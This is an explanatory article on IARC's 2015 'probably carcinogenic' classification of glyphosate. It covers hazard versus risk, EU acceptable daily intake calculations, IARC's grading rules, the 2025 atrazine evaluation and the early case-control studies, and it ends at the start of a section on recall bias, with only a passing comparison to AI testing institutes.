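# IARC's glyphosate classification: a cancer hazard finding without regulatory power, and its lessons for AI testing institutes

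## IARC, glyphosate, and the difference between a hazard and a risk

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) is the specialised cancer agency of the World Health Organization. In March 2015 it classified glyphosate, the active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC could not ban Roundup or require a warning label, and the regulators that could, in the United States and the European Union, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. Lawsuits followed anyway. The first round of settlements alone covered more than 100,000 claims and cost $10.1 to $10.9 billion, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026). Several governments have since set up institutes that test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Like IARC, these institutes report their findings but have no regulatory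 power.

### What IARC does, and where its powers end

The World Health Assembly created IARC on 20 May 1965 and based it in Lyon, France. IARC soon received requests for lists of chemicals known or suspected to cause cancer. In 1970 an advisory committee recommended that experts prepare a compendium, and a year later IARC's Governing Council resolved to start one. This became the IARC Monographs, the programme in which invited experts classify agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Agents include chemicals, mixtures, physical agents, organisms and even occupations. IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the published rules of the programme, gives work as a painter as an example.

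A separate Working Group of outside scientists writes each volume. IARC chooses the members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and they meet in Lyon for about eight days to try to reach consensus. IARC staff coordinate the work, but during the evaluation they may only explain the rules. The glyphosate group had 17 members from 11 countries and met from 3 to 10 March 2015 (IARC, 2015). It reviewed four other pesticides in the same week. It put glyphosate in Group 2A, one step below "carcinogenic to humans".

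IARC does not set exposure limits, require labels or ban anything, and it does not recommend such measures either. The Preamble leaves regulation and legislation to governments and other organisations, whose options depend on local conditions and national priorities. But it also states that identifying a cancer hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", either directly or through a risk assessment, without specifying who should act or how.

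### Glyphosate, Roundup and non-Hodgkin lymphoma

Glyphosate kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make three amino acids. Some microbes also have this enzyme, but animals do not. Monsanto, an American agricultural company, began selling glyphosate as Roundup in 1974. Farmers adopted it quickly, especially once Monsanto offered crops engineered to survive it, so that one spraying killed the weeds but not the crop. Worldwide use of glyphosate herbicides grew about a hundredfold between the late 1970s and 2016. Monsanto's last commercially important US patent on glyphosate expired in 2000, and many other companies now sell it.

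The German drug and agriculture group Bayer bought Monsanto for $63 billion in 2018 and inherited the lawsuits, according to *Milliárd dolláros egyezség a glifozát-ügyben* (2026) in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság. Bayer later retired the Monsanto name, though court papers still use it.

People spray glyphosate as part of a commercial product, called a formulation. Glyphosate on its own passes poorly into leaves, so makers add a wetting agent, or surfactant, and often other ingredients. The formulation that EU assessors examined in their latest review, MON 52276, holds 360 grams of glyphosate per litre. The farmers in human studies used formulations, while the animal cancer studies behind IARC's finding used pure glyphosate. The evidence on the added ingredients also has gaps. Álvarez, Arena and colleagues (2023), in *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance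 glyphosate*, noted that one component, present in a significant amount in MON 52276, had no data on repeated doses. The national experts thought the available information was sufficient, but the EU agency did not.

Almost everyone is exposed to some glyphosate. The 2026 FactCheck.org article *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* reports that most Americans have a detectable amount in their urine and that the body clears it quickly. Farm workers probably have the highest exposures, and food, especially grains and legumes, carries traces. Glyphosate is less acutely toxic than table salt, since it takes more than 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight to kill half of a group of rats. But this figure doesn't show whether long exposure causes cancer.

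The cancer in dispute is non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL), a group of cancers of the lymphatic system. Some studies found more NHL among people who apply glyphosate, and others did not. People who have never handled a herbicide also get NHL, so a diagnosis alone does not show the cause.

### Who may decide

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers pesticides under the federal pesticide law, FIFRA, and approves each product's label. The European Union splits this work among several bodies. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), through its Committee for Risk Assessment, gives an opinion on whether a substance meets the legal criteria for a hazard class such as "carcinogenic". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks of the active substance and advises on whether it can be expected to meet the conditions for approval. The European Commission and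 the member states decide whether to approve the active substance. National governments then decide whether to authorise each formulation.

EFSA and ECHA are therefore advisers, more like IARC than EPA in this respect. But EU law makes their advice part of the regulatory procedure. When a company applies to renew a pesticide's approval, EFSA must normally adopt a conclusion within a fixed number of months, and the Commission decides after receiving it. By contrast, IARC's rules don't require any government to receive a Monograph or respond to it.

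### Hazard and risk in IARC's own words

The 2015 Working Group was bound by IARC's January 2006 rules, which defined a cancer hazard as an agent "capable of causing cancer under some circumstances" and a cancer risk as "an estimate of the carcinogenic effects expected from exposure to a cancer hazard". The 2019 edition dropped "under some circumstances" and defined risk more precisely as "an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur given some level of exposure". Regulators commonly use "hazard" for both the agent and its capacity to do harm, but the difference doesn't matter here.

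Let $r(d)$ be the extra probability that a person develops cancer after exposure at dose $d$. Something is a cancer hazard if $r(d) > 0$ for at least one dose (or, more generally, one set of circumstances) that a person could encounter. The risk at a particular dose is the value of $r(d)$ at that dose. One positive value is enough to make a substance a hazard, even if hardly anyone is ever exposed to that much of it, so a substance can be a hazard while the risk to nearly everyone is tiny.

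The word "probably" in Group 2A describes the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at some dose. IARC (2018) warns in its questions and answers that the categories do not measure how likely cancer is at a given exposure, so "probably carcinogenic" does not mean "will probably give you cancer". For example, IARC has placed both tobacco smoke and processed meat in Group 1, its highest category, because the experts are equally sure that each can cause cancer, even though tobacco smoke causes far more cancers.

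IARC's choice of title for the series made this distinction harder for the public to follow. The original title referred to the "evaluation of carcinogenic risk of chemicals to man", and "risks" stayed in the title until 2019, when "identification of carcinogenic hazards" replaced it. The glyphosate volume therefore had "risks" in its title, although IARC's rules confined the experts to evaluating hazards. IARC acknowledged the mismatch in its 2006 rules, which noted that the programme evaluated hazards "despite the historical presence of the word 'risks' in the title".

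IARC has given different reasons for identifying hazards without putting a number on the risk. In 2006 it said that new uses or unforeseen exposures might one day bring much higher risks than current ones. In 2019 it said that exposure may be low but very widespread, and that in many populations nobody has measured it. Both positions are reasonable, and they mean that IARC will keep naming hazards in cases where a regulator, looking at present exposures, sees little need to act.

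### How regulators arrive at an acceptable daily intake

EFSA describes risk assessment as four steps: hazard identification, hazard characterisation, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. IARC carries out the first step. Its Working Groups may describe how cancer rates rise with exposure within the range that human studies have covered, but the 2019 rules bar them from extrapolating to lower doses or from animals to people. Regulators need these extrapolations to assess the risk from food.

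The usual tool is the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount that regulators consider a person can take in every day over a lifetime without appreciable harm, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. To derive it, assessors find the highest dose in each animal study at which the animals showed no harmful effect, called the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL). They then divide a low, reliable NOAEL by a safety factor, also called an uncertainty factor. The standard factor is 100, which by convention combines a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than the test animals with another factor of ten in case some people are more sensitive than others.

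For glyphosate the decisive study lasted 90 days and used dogs. At 252 milligrams per kilogram per day the dogs ate less and their blood showed signs of strain on the liver. At the next dose down, 53 milligrams, the assessors saw no harmful effect. Hence:

$$\text{ADI} = \frac{\text{NOAEL}}{\text{uncertainty factor}} = \frac{53}{100} = 0.53 \approx 0.5 \text{ mg per kg of body weight per day}$$

Álvarez and colleagues found support for the figure in a two-year rat study with a NOAEL of 59.4 and in a rabbit study with a NOAEL of 50. The previous EU assessment, in 2015, had reached the same ADI by a different route. According to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a review of that assessment, it started from a NOAEL of 50 in pregnant rabbits, which divided by 100 gives 0.5. In the later review, the assessors doubted the reliability of that rabbit study and used data from dogs instead.

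The two EU figures agree, which can give a false impression of precision. Canada and Australia use 0.3, as *Glyphosate internal dose estimation* reports, and a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency settled on 1 in 2016. The latest EU review also considered a value of 0.1, which *Glyphosate and AMPA in Human Urine of HBM4EU-Aligned Studies* used in its calculations. That value came from a rat study with a NOAEL of 10, above which the salivary glands showed microscopic abnormalities. EFSA set those changes aside as a local effect that might not be harmful and might not matter for people. If it had judged them differently, the same arithmetic would have produced an ADI one-fifth as large.

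### One hazard, several doses

For an adult of 75 kilograms, the standard weight in that urine study, the acceptable intake at the EU value of 0.5 is 0.5 × 75 = 37.5 milligrams of glyphosate a day.

EFSA estimates exposure with a model that combines typical diets from across Europe with the residues that crops contain. For the uses under review in 2023, Álvarez and colleagues put the highest long-term intake in any of these diets at 3% of the ADI, for Dutch toddlers, who eat a lot for their size. Three per cent of 0.5 is 0.015 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. At that rate, a 12-kilogram toddler would take in 0.18 milligrams a day. The 75-kilogram adult would take in 1.1 milligrams a day if they ate as much for their weight as a toddler does.

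The estimate is provisional because studies of residues in follow-on crops were missing, and it covers only the uses that the applicants had put forward. An earlier EFSA report, *Review of the existing maximum residue levels for glyphosate* (2018), covered every use authorised at the time and included residues in genetically modified crops. It put the highest long-term intake at 9.1% of the ADI, rising to 19%, for British toddlers, when international residue limits for traded food were added. EFSA called those results indicative too.

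The table converts each estimate to the 75-kilogram adult and sets it beside the doses from the dog study.

| Level of intake | mg per kg of body weight per day | mg per day at 75 kg | Share of the EU's ADI | IARC classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest diet, uses reviewed in 2023 | 0.015 | 1.1 | 3% | Group 2A |
| Highest diet, all authorised uses, 2018 | 0.046 | 3.4 | 9.1% | Group 2A |
| Highest diet with international limits, 2018 | 0.095 | 7.1 | 19% | Group 2A |
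| Acceptable daily intake | 0.5 | 37.5 | 100% | Group 2A |
| No harmful effect in dogs | 53 | 3,975 | 10,600% | Group 2A |
| Liver strain in dogs | 252 | 18,900 | 50,400% | Group 2A |

The last column is the same in every row because IARC does not classify by dose. The dose differs by a factor of nearly 17,000 between the top and bottom rows. At the 2023 estimate, the diet delivers about 1/3,500 of the dose that did not harm the dogs.

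Urine offers a second way to estimate intake, one that does not depend on guesses about what people eat. The authors of the urine study work backwards from the concentration $C$:

$$\text{share of ADI} = \frac{C \times V}{w \times f \times \text{ADI}}$$

Here $V$ is the daily volume of urine (2 litres), $w$ is body weight and $f$ is the fraction of swallowed glyphosate that leaves in the urine, which they set at 0.57%. At a urine concentration of 1 microgram per litre, the 75-kilogram adult's estimated intake is 0.9% of the ADI of 0.5, or 4.7% of the rejected ADI of 0.1. The estimate is very sensitive to $f$, since doubling $f$ halves the estimated intake.

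Two cautions apply to all of these percentages. First, an intake at 3% of the ADI is a ratio of exposure to a limit, not a 3% chance of harm. The calculation doesn't include the probability of cancer, which is what IARC means by "risk". Second, the limit itself is based on effects on the liver and appetite, not on cancer.

Setting an ADI also requires assuming that there is a dose below which harm does not occur. Toxicologists usually do not assume such a threshold for substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA. EFSA could assume a threshold for glyphosate because it had concluded, in line with ECHA, that glyphosate was unlikely to damage DNA, and because ECHA had found no case for classifying it as a carcinogen. IARC's Working Group had called the evidence for DNA damage "strong". ECHA's opinion, like IARC's, was about hazard, and it reached the opposite conclusion. So it is too simple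 to say, as people on both sides sometimes do, that IARC looked at hazard, the regulators looked at risk, and the two never really disagreed.

Most of the people who went to court had sprayed Roundup, so exposure through food does not settle the matter for them either. For people who spray, the EU uses a separate limit on the amount that enters the body. Since only about 20% of swallowed glyphosate is absorbed, EFSA multiplies 0.5 by 0.2 and gets 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, or 7.5 milligrams a day for the adult in the example. Its models put users in ordinary workwear below that limit for every use under review. These predictions are for European farm practice in the 2020s and do not show how much an American groundskeeper absorbed in the 1990s.

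### Main dates, 1974 to November 2026

- 1974: Monsanto brings Roundup to market.
- 20 March 2015: IARC publishes its classification of glyphosate in Group 2A.
- November 2015: EFSA finds glyphosate unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people.
- 2017: ECHA finds no grounds to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. EPA, in a human health risk assessment, identifies no risks of concern from food, drinking water or home use.
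- 27 November 2017: the European Commission extends the EU approval by five years, by the account in *The need for independent research on the health effects of glyphosate-based herbicides*.
- 2018: Bayer buys Monsanto.
- 2020: Bayer announces agreements worth up to $10.9 billion to settle Roundup claims.
- 30 May 2022: ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment again finds that a carcinogen classification is not justified.
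- July 2023: EFSA publishes its second full conclusion on glyphosate.
- 28 November 2023: the European Commission adopts the regulation that renews the approval until 15 December 2033, a date given in Notizie.it's *Bayer, approvato accordo da 7,25 miliardi sul Roundup*.
- December 2025: a journal retracts a review of glyphosate's safety from 2000 over Monsanto's part in writing it.
- 17 February 2026: Bayer proposes a $7.25 billion settlement of current and future claims.
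- 18 February 2026: President Trump signs an executive order to promote US production of glyphosate herbicides.
- 25 June 2026: the US Supreme Court rules for Monsanto in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, by seven votes to two according to Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?*.
- 29 October 2026: a St Louis jury finds for Monsanto in the first Roundup trial after that ruling, as told in The Straits Times' *Bayer wins Roundup weedkiller cancer trial while awaiting settlement ruling*.
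- 20 November 2026: a Missouri state court gives final approval to the $7.25 billion settlement.

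## How IARC's rules produced "probably carcinogenic"

The experts who met in Lyon in March 2015 worked under IARC's January 2006 Preamble, which set out which studies they could use, how to grade the evidence and which group each combination of grades should lead to. They had some discretion, but anyone with the rules and the grades can follow most of the steps that led to "probably carcinogenic".

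### How an evaluation runs

IARC reviews an agent only if people are exposed to it and there is already some evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer. An outside Advisory Group recommends priorities about every five years. IARC rarely reviews substances that nobody suspects, so a high share of positive findings does not by itself show that the programme is biased.

About a year before a working group meets, IARC staff announce which agents it will review and, in consultation with other experts, choose its members. IARC's 2006 rules require staff to consider the balance of scientific views as well as expertise and conflicts of interest. Members serve as individuals, not as delegates of a government or employer.

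Other people may attend but may not take part in the evaluation itself. An expert with a conflict of interest can come as an "invited specialist" and contribute knowledge, health agencies can send representatives, and companies or other interested bodies can send observers. An EPA representative and a Monsanto observer attended the March 2015 meeting, according to the participant list in *Carcinogenicity of tetrachlorvinphos, parathion, malathion, diazinon, and glyphosate* by Guyton, Loomis and colleagues (2015), the short summary that IARC staff published in *The Lancet Oncology*.

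Members prepare drafts before they meet in Lyon, where they split into four subgroups covering exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals, and mechanisms (how an agent might cause cancer). Someone with no connection to a study must write or review its summary. The whole group then reviews the drafts, settles the grades and agrees on a classification.

Members put their own comments on a study in square brackets. One such comment in the glyphosate volume, IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), concerns a study of British workers who sprayed weeds for local councils. The study reported much higher air concentrations than other studies had, and the group noted that it could not confirm whether the figures referred to glyphosate or the whole spray fluid.

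Working Group members aim for consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The rules do not require a vote, but the chair may poll members when it is unclear whether they agree. If they differ significantly over the science, the Monograph should summarise the alternative views and indicate how much support each had. A Monograph is therefore the group's joint position, and some members might have chosen a different category on their own.

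### Publicly available studies only

A Working Group may use studies of cancer and its mechanisms only if a journal has published or accepted them, or if they appear in public government reports. The rules make a rare exception for doctoral theses and similar finished, public documents. These limits are meant to let outsiders check the group's reasoning against the same evidence.

This restriction matters a great deal for pesticides because companies commission many of the animal studies and send them to regulators without publishing them. The rule still allows company studies to be considered. The glyphosate volume cites several EPA reviews of them, including one of a 1983 feeding study in mice, because EPA had made its reviews public. But the Working Group left out some industry cancer studies that were available only as summary tables in an online supplement to a journal article. IARC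 explained that the tables lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment. The Working Group considered about 1,000 publications and other sources, and the Monograph cites 269.

This policy can exclude well-conducted but unpublished studies, and the studies that companies keep private may differ systematically from the ones they publish. A regulator with access to the full reports may see something that IARC's experts could not. But outsiders cannot easily check a conclusion that rests on confidential files.

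The 2019 rules still required studies to be public but tried to make more of them eligible. For regulated products such as pesticides, IARC now gives regulators, and companies through them, a chance to make unpublished studies public before the meeting. The Working Group can use these studies only if there is enough information to judge their quality and check for selective reporting. For the weedkiller atrazine, IARC set a deadline of 22 September 2025, five weeks before the experts met.

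### Grading humans, animals and mechanisms separately

The group gives the human evidence one of four grades. "Sufficient" means the group considers a causal relationship established and has ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. "Limited" means the group finds a causal explanation credible but cannot rule out one or more of these with the same confidence. In a study of farmers, for example, bias could arise if people with cancer remember their past spraying better than healthy people do. Confounding could arise if farmers who spray glyphosate also use another pesticide that causes the cancer.

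"Inadequate" means that the studies are too poor, too inconsistent or too small to support a conclusion either way, or that there aren't any. The fourth grade, "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity", requires several adequate studies that cover the full range of known human exposures and consistently find no association, with little statistical uncertainty. IARC notes that even such studies can't exclude a very small risk.

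IARC grades animal evidence with the same words but different criteria. Evidence is "sufficient" if the agent causes cancer in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. A well-conducted study that finds extra tumours in both sexes of one species can also be enough, and occasionally a single striking result can be too. A "sufficient" grade here means only that the agent causes cancer in laboratory animals, not that the evidence is enough to conclude that it causes cancer in people.

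Mechanistic evidence comes from studies of cells, animals and sometimes exposed people. Under the 2006 rules, a working group rated this evidence "weak", "moderate" or "strong", then asked whether the mechanism was likely to operate in humans.

### How the grades combine

The table gives the main combinations under both sets of rules. "Less than sufficient" covers the "limited" and "inadequate" grades.

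| Humans | Animals | Mechanisms | Group, 2006 rules | Group, 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | 1 | 1 |
| Less than sufficient | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed humans | 1, exceptionally | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any other grade | 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2B, exceptionally 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Less than strong | 2B, exceptionally 2A | 2B |
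| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, and relevant to humans | 2A in some cases | 2A if shown in human cells or tissues |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Any other grade | 2B | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2B possible | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Less than strong | Usually 3 | 3 |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 3, exceptionally | 3 |
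| Suggests no cancer | Suggests no cancer | Not needed | 4 | 3, with an added sentence |

Both editions also allow Group 2A for an agent that clearly belongs, on mechanistic grounds, to a class with members already in Group 1 or 2A. Group 3 means "not classifiable", which usually reflects gaps in the research and is not a finding of safety. IARC abolished Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", in 2019. A Working Group can now only add a sentence to a Group 3 finding saying that the agent is well studied and shows no carcinogenic activity.

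The 2006 rules allowed a Working Group to place an agent in a higher or lower category than a strict reading of the table would indicate, on the ground that no set of criteria can cover every relevant factor. The table therefore gave a default classification, and the experts made the final decision.

The revised Preamble of January 2019 followed the recommendations of an Advisory Group that met in 2018 (IARC, 2019). The largest change was that IARC now grades mechanistic evidence as a full third stream, alongside human and animal evidence. It does so largely by asking whether an agent shows the "key characteristics of carcinogens", which are properties that known human carcinogens often share, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation. An agent now usually enters Group 2A by meeting two of three conditions: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic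 evidence. At least one of the two must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues.

The American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical makers, objected to this change. It argued that a positive laboratory test for one of these characteristics is not good evidence that a substance causes cancer, and that IARC would use such results to move agents into higher groups. The association has an interest in the outcome, since its members make many of the chemicals under review. But it is right that the new rules give such evidence more weight, as the next two examples show.

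### Glyphosate in March 2015

The Working Group graded the human evidence on glyphosate "limited", for non-Hodgkin lymphoma only. Studies comparing people with and without the disease in the United States, Canada and Sweden had found an association, but a large study that followed American pesticide users over time had not. The group graded the animal evidence "sufficient". Guyton and colleagues cite tumours in male mice in two separate studies, which fits the "two independent studies in one species" test.

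On mechanisms, the group found "strong" evidence that both glyphosate and its formulations are genotoxic, meaning that they damage DNA or chromosomes. It also reported that glyphosate causes oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive molecules that can injure cells.

IARC puts a substance in Group 2A when the evidence that it causes cancer is limited in humans and sufficient in animals. The mechanistic evidence independently supported glyphosate's classification but wasn't needed to reach it.

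The group evaluated four insecticides in the same week. Malathion received the same three grades as glyphosate and was also placed in Group 2A. The other three received different grades, so they help show how glyphosate would have been classified if one of its grades had changed.

| Change to glyphosate's grades | Group, 2006 rules | Group, 2019 rules | Comparable agent at the same meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
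| None | 2A | 2A | Malathion (2A) |
| Humans: sufficient | 1 | 1 | None |
| Humans: inadequate | 2B, or 2A if the mechanism operates in humans | 2B, or 2A with strong evidence in human cells or tissues | Parathion and tetrachlorvinphos (2B) |
| Animals: limited | 2B, exceptionally 2A | 2A | Diazinon (2A) |
| Mechanisms: less than strong | 2A | 2A | None |
| Humans: inadequate; animals: limited; mechanisms: weak | 3 | 3 | None |

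The evidence that diazinon causes cancer was limited in both humans and animals. A strict reading of the 2006 rules would have put it in Group 2B, but the experts placed it in 2A because the mechanistic evidence was strong. They would probably have done the same for glyphosate if the animal evidence had been weaker. The 2019 rules made this exception a standard basis for classifying an agent in 2A.

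A lower grade for the human evidence would have mattered more. Parathion had inadequate evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals, and it was placed in Group 2B even though it had damaged DNA in human cells in the laboratory. If the human evidence for glyphosate had also been graded inadequate, glyphosate could well have been placed in 2B too, although the working group could still have argued for 2A because glyphosate's mechanistic evidence was stronger.

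Downgrading any one line of evidence would not have taken glyphosate out of Group 2. Limited evidence in humans is enough for at least 2B, and sufficient evidence in animals normally is too. Under the 2006 rules, strong mechanistic evidence could also support 2B on its own. A critic who wants to show that IARC should have put glyphosate in Group 3 ("not classifiable") therefore has to dispute the human studies, the animal studies and the mechanistic evidence of DNA damage.

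### Strength of evidence is not danger

Under the 2006 rules, "probably" and "possibly" have "no quantitative significance", so an agent's group gives no information about the size of the risk. Tobacco smoke and processed meat, for example, are both in Group 1. When the World Health Organization explained the processed-meat finding in October 2015, it cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from smoking. It also reported that eating 50 grams of processed meat every day is associated with an 18% higher risk of colorectal cancer. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over. The death counts depend partly on how many people smoke or eat processed meat, but both comparisons indicate that smoking is much more dangerous.

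In March 2015, IARC put glyphosate in a higher cancer category than parathion, a highly toxic insecticide that can poison someone within hours and whose use governments have severely restricted since the 1980s. Glyphosate has very low acute toxicity, but acute toxicity has no bearing on the category. Glyphosate was placed higher because there was limited evidence that it causes cancer in humans and inadequate evidence that parathion does.

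An agent can also change groups without becoming any more or less dangerous. IARC (2026) reported in its July newsletter that 24 agents had entered Group 1 since a review of the whole group in 2008 and 2009. It added that the evidence had strengthened for several Group 2A agents due for evaluation by 2029, so some of them may move up to Group 1.

### Are hazard-only categories outmoded?

The toxicologist Alan Boobis and colleagues (2016) argued against classifying carcinogens by hazard alone, as both IARC and EU law do, in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded and serve neither science nor society*.

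The critics argue that classification schemes like IARC's rest on a 1970s idea that chemicals divide into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. Toxicologists now know that agents cause cancer in different ways and at very different doses. IARC can reply that it grades evidence on more than two levels and has given mechanisms a growing role since 1991. But the criticism is partly right, because IARC uses mechanisms to judge whether an agent can cause cancer, and no rule lowers an agent's group if it does so only at high doses.

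Boobis and colleagues add that one category can therefore contain agents of hugely different potency, such as processed meat and mustard gas. IARC doesn't dispute this, and its rules state that the categories do not refer to potency. The disagreement is over whether this is a defect, which depends on how people use the categories.

The critics' main complaint is that classification by hazard alone leads to health scares, unnecessary costs and the loss of useful products. This is a claim about how people react, so logic alone cannot settle it, but IARC's wording has given it some support. "Risks" stayed in the title of the series until 2019, and "probably" is still in the name of Group 2A. IARC has published explanations for the public, but a reader who sees only the label could easily take it for a statement about the chance of getting cancer.

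Boobis and colleagues conclude that assessors should consider hazard, dose and exposure together and produce one balanced judgement. IARC argues for keeping the steps separate because exposure is unknown in many populations and options for prevention differ between countries. A single IARC assessment would have to assume a level of exposure that might be far too low for farm workers in one country and far too high for consumers in another. A risk assessment also starts from a hazard finding, so merging the two would still require the kind of judgement IARC makes.

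Neil Pearce and more than a hundred other scientists defended the programme in *IARC Monographs* (2015), a year before the article by Boobis and colleagues appeared. They examined complaints that Working Groups overlooked weaknesses in studies and that members were biased, and found them unconvincing. They argued that disagreement by some scientists with some classifications does not show that the process has failed. Their article is a better answer to the charge that IARC identifies hazards badly than to the charge that it shouldn't publish hazard findings on their own.

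IARC kept the hazard-only design when it revised its rules in 2019. The critics have a good argument against treating an IARC group as a measure of danger. Their argument against identifying hazards as a separate step is weaker, because the harm they describe arises mainly when someone acts on the label without asking about the dose. Their proposal would not have prevented the dispute over glyphosate, because the European agencies also disagreed with IARC about whether it was a cancer hazard.

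### Atrazine in November 2025

Atrazine is one of the most widely used herbicides in the world. American farmers spray it on corn and sorghum, while the European Union has banned it. IARC placed it in Group 3 in 1998. In 2024 an Advisory Group gave it high priority for a new evaluation because researchers had since published new studies in people, in animals and on mechanisms.

A Working Group of 22 scientists from 12 countries met in Lyon from 28 October to 4 November 2025. It placed the herbicides atrazine and alachlor in Group 2A and the fungicide vinclozolin in Group 2B (Cattley, De Roos and colleagues, 2025, *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin*).

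| Agent | Humans | Animals | Mechanisms | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrazine | Limited | Sufficient | Strong, in experimental systems | 2A |
| Alachlor | Limited | Sufficient | Strong, in experimental systems | 2A |
| Vinclozolin | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in experimental systems | 2B |

Atrazine qualified for Group 2A in two ways under the 2019 rules. Limited evidence in humans was enough when combined with either sufficient evidence in animals or strong mechanistic evidence, and atrazine had both. It would therefore have stayed in 2A even if the experts had rejected every animal cancer study.

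The human evidence on atrazine and non-Hodgkin lymphoma as a whole was mixed, and the experts graded it "inadequate". They found "limited" evidence only for one subtype, in which part of chromosome 14 in the cancer cells has moved to chromosome 18. Two studies had found much higher odds of this subtype among people exposed to atrazine or closely related herbicides, but no increase in the other cases of lymphoma.

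IARC's question-and-answer document (2025) explains the experts' reasoning and shows how a group decides between "limited" and "sufficient". The experts thought that exposure to other pesticides could not explain so large an increase. They also thought faulty memory was an unlikely explanation, because patients would not have known whether their cancer cells had the genetic change, so those who had it had no special reason to over-report their use of atrazine. But few studies had looked at the subtype and their results were imprecise, so the experts could not rule out chance and kept the grade at "limited".

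The Working Group applied similar caution to alachlor. The human evidence came from one large, well-conducted study of American pesticide users, which found that laryngeal cancer became more common as exposure increased. The association remained after adjustment for smoking, alcohol and other pesticides, and the group was satisfied that bias and confounding did not explain it. However, nobody had predicted a link with this cancer, and the group could not rule out chance from a single study.

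Atrazine's classification in Group 2A is easier to overturn than glyphosate's in one respect, because it depends on two studies of one form of lymphoma, published in 2001 and 2006. If the experts had rejected those studies and graded the human evidence "inadequate", the rules would have put atrazine in Group 2B with vinclozolin, because its strong mechanistic evidence came from experimental systems and not specifically from human cells or tissues.

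The group also had access to more regulatory material than one might expect from the published-studies rule. EPA had posted its evaluations of company studies on its website, and the experts used seven EPA documents on atrazine alone.

EPA still dismissed the classification. According to The New Lede's *EPA dismisses new cancer warning on atrazine, echoing Syngenta criticisms* (2025), an agency representative accused IARC of stirring up fear and objected that the full assessment would not appear until late 2026 or 2027. EPA's earlier reviews had found that the evidence as a whole did not support a link between atrazine and cancer in people. The agency said it would consider any new science once IARC published the full volume, and atrazine stayed on the American market in the meantime.

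## What the studies of people show

IARC's experts graded the human evidence on glyphosate "limited", meaning they found the link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma credible but not established. Much larger studies have appeared since 2015, and most of their risk estimates are lower than those the experts had.

### The case-control studies

Most of the early evidence came from case-control studies. In these studies, researchers find people who already have a disease (the cases) and similar people who do not (the controls), then ask both groups about their past. The design suits rare cancers because researchers do not have to wait for people to fall ill.

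De Roos and colleagues (2003), in *Integrative assessment of multiple pesticides as risk factors for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma among men*, pooled three such studies from Iowa, Minnesota, Kansas and Nebraska. They had usable answers from 650 men with the disease and 1,933 without it. Of these, 36 cases and 61 controls had used glyphosate. Dividing the odds of past use among cases by the odds among controls gives the odds ratio:

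$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{36/614}{61/1872} \approx 1.8$$

For a disease this rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is the risk in exposed people divided by the risk in unexposed people. A value of 1 means no association. After adjusting for age, state and more than 40 other pesticides, De Roos and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.0. The interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well if chance is the only source of error. It is wide here because only 36 cases had used glyphosate. A more conservative statistical model of the same data gave an odds ratio of 1.6, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.8, which includes 1.

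The Canadian study, by McDuffie and colleagues (2001), covered men in six provinces. Two Swedish papers, by Hardell and colleagues (2002) and Eriksson and colleagues (2008), covered different groups of patients. The 2002 paper also included hairy cell leukaemia, a rare lymphoma.

| Study | Cases and controls | Cases who used glyphosate | Odds ratio, any use | Odds ratio, heavier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
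| United States, 2003 | 650 and 1,933 | 36 | 2.1 (1.1 to 4.0) | Not reported |
| Canada, 2001 | 517 and 1,506 | 51 | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7) | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.7), over two days a year |
| Sweden, 2002 | 515 and 1,141 | 8 | 1.9 (0.6 to 6.2) | Not reported |
| Sweden, 2008 | 910 and 1,016 | 29 | 2.0 (1.1 to 3.7) | 2.4 (1.0 to 5.4), over ten days in total |

In the Canadian study, the excess was confined to men who used glyphosate for more than two days a year, as one would expect from a real effect. But the 2008 Swedish estimate fell from 2.0 to 1.5, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.9, when the researchers adjusted for other pesticides.

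IARC's experts also had a French case-control study that found no association and early results from a large American cohort that showed almost none. When they combined the main studies, they got a relative risk of 1.3, with a confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.65. The lower end is barely above 1, and the interval does not account for bias.

### Memory and other pesticides

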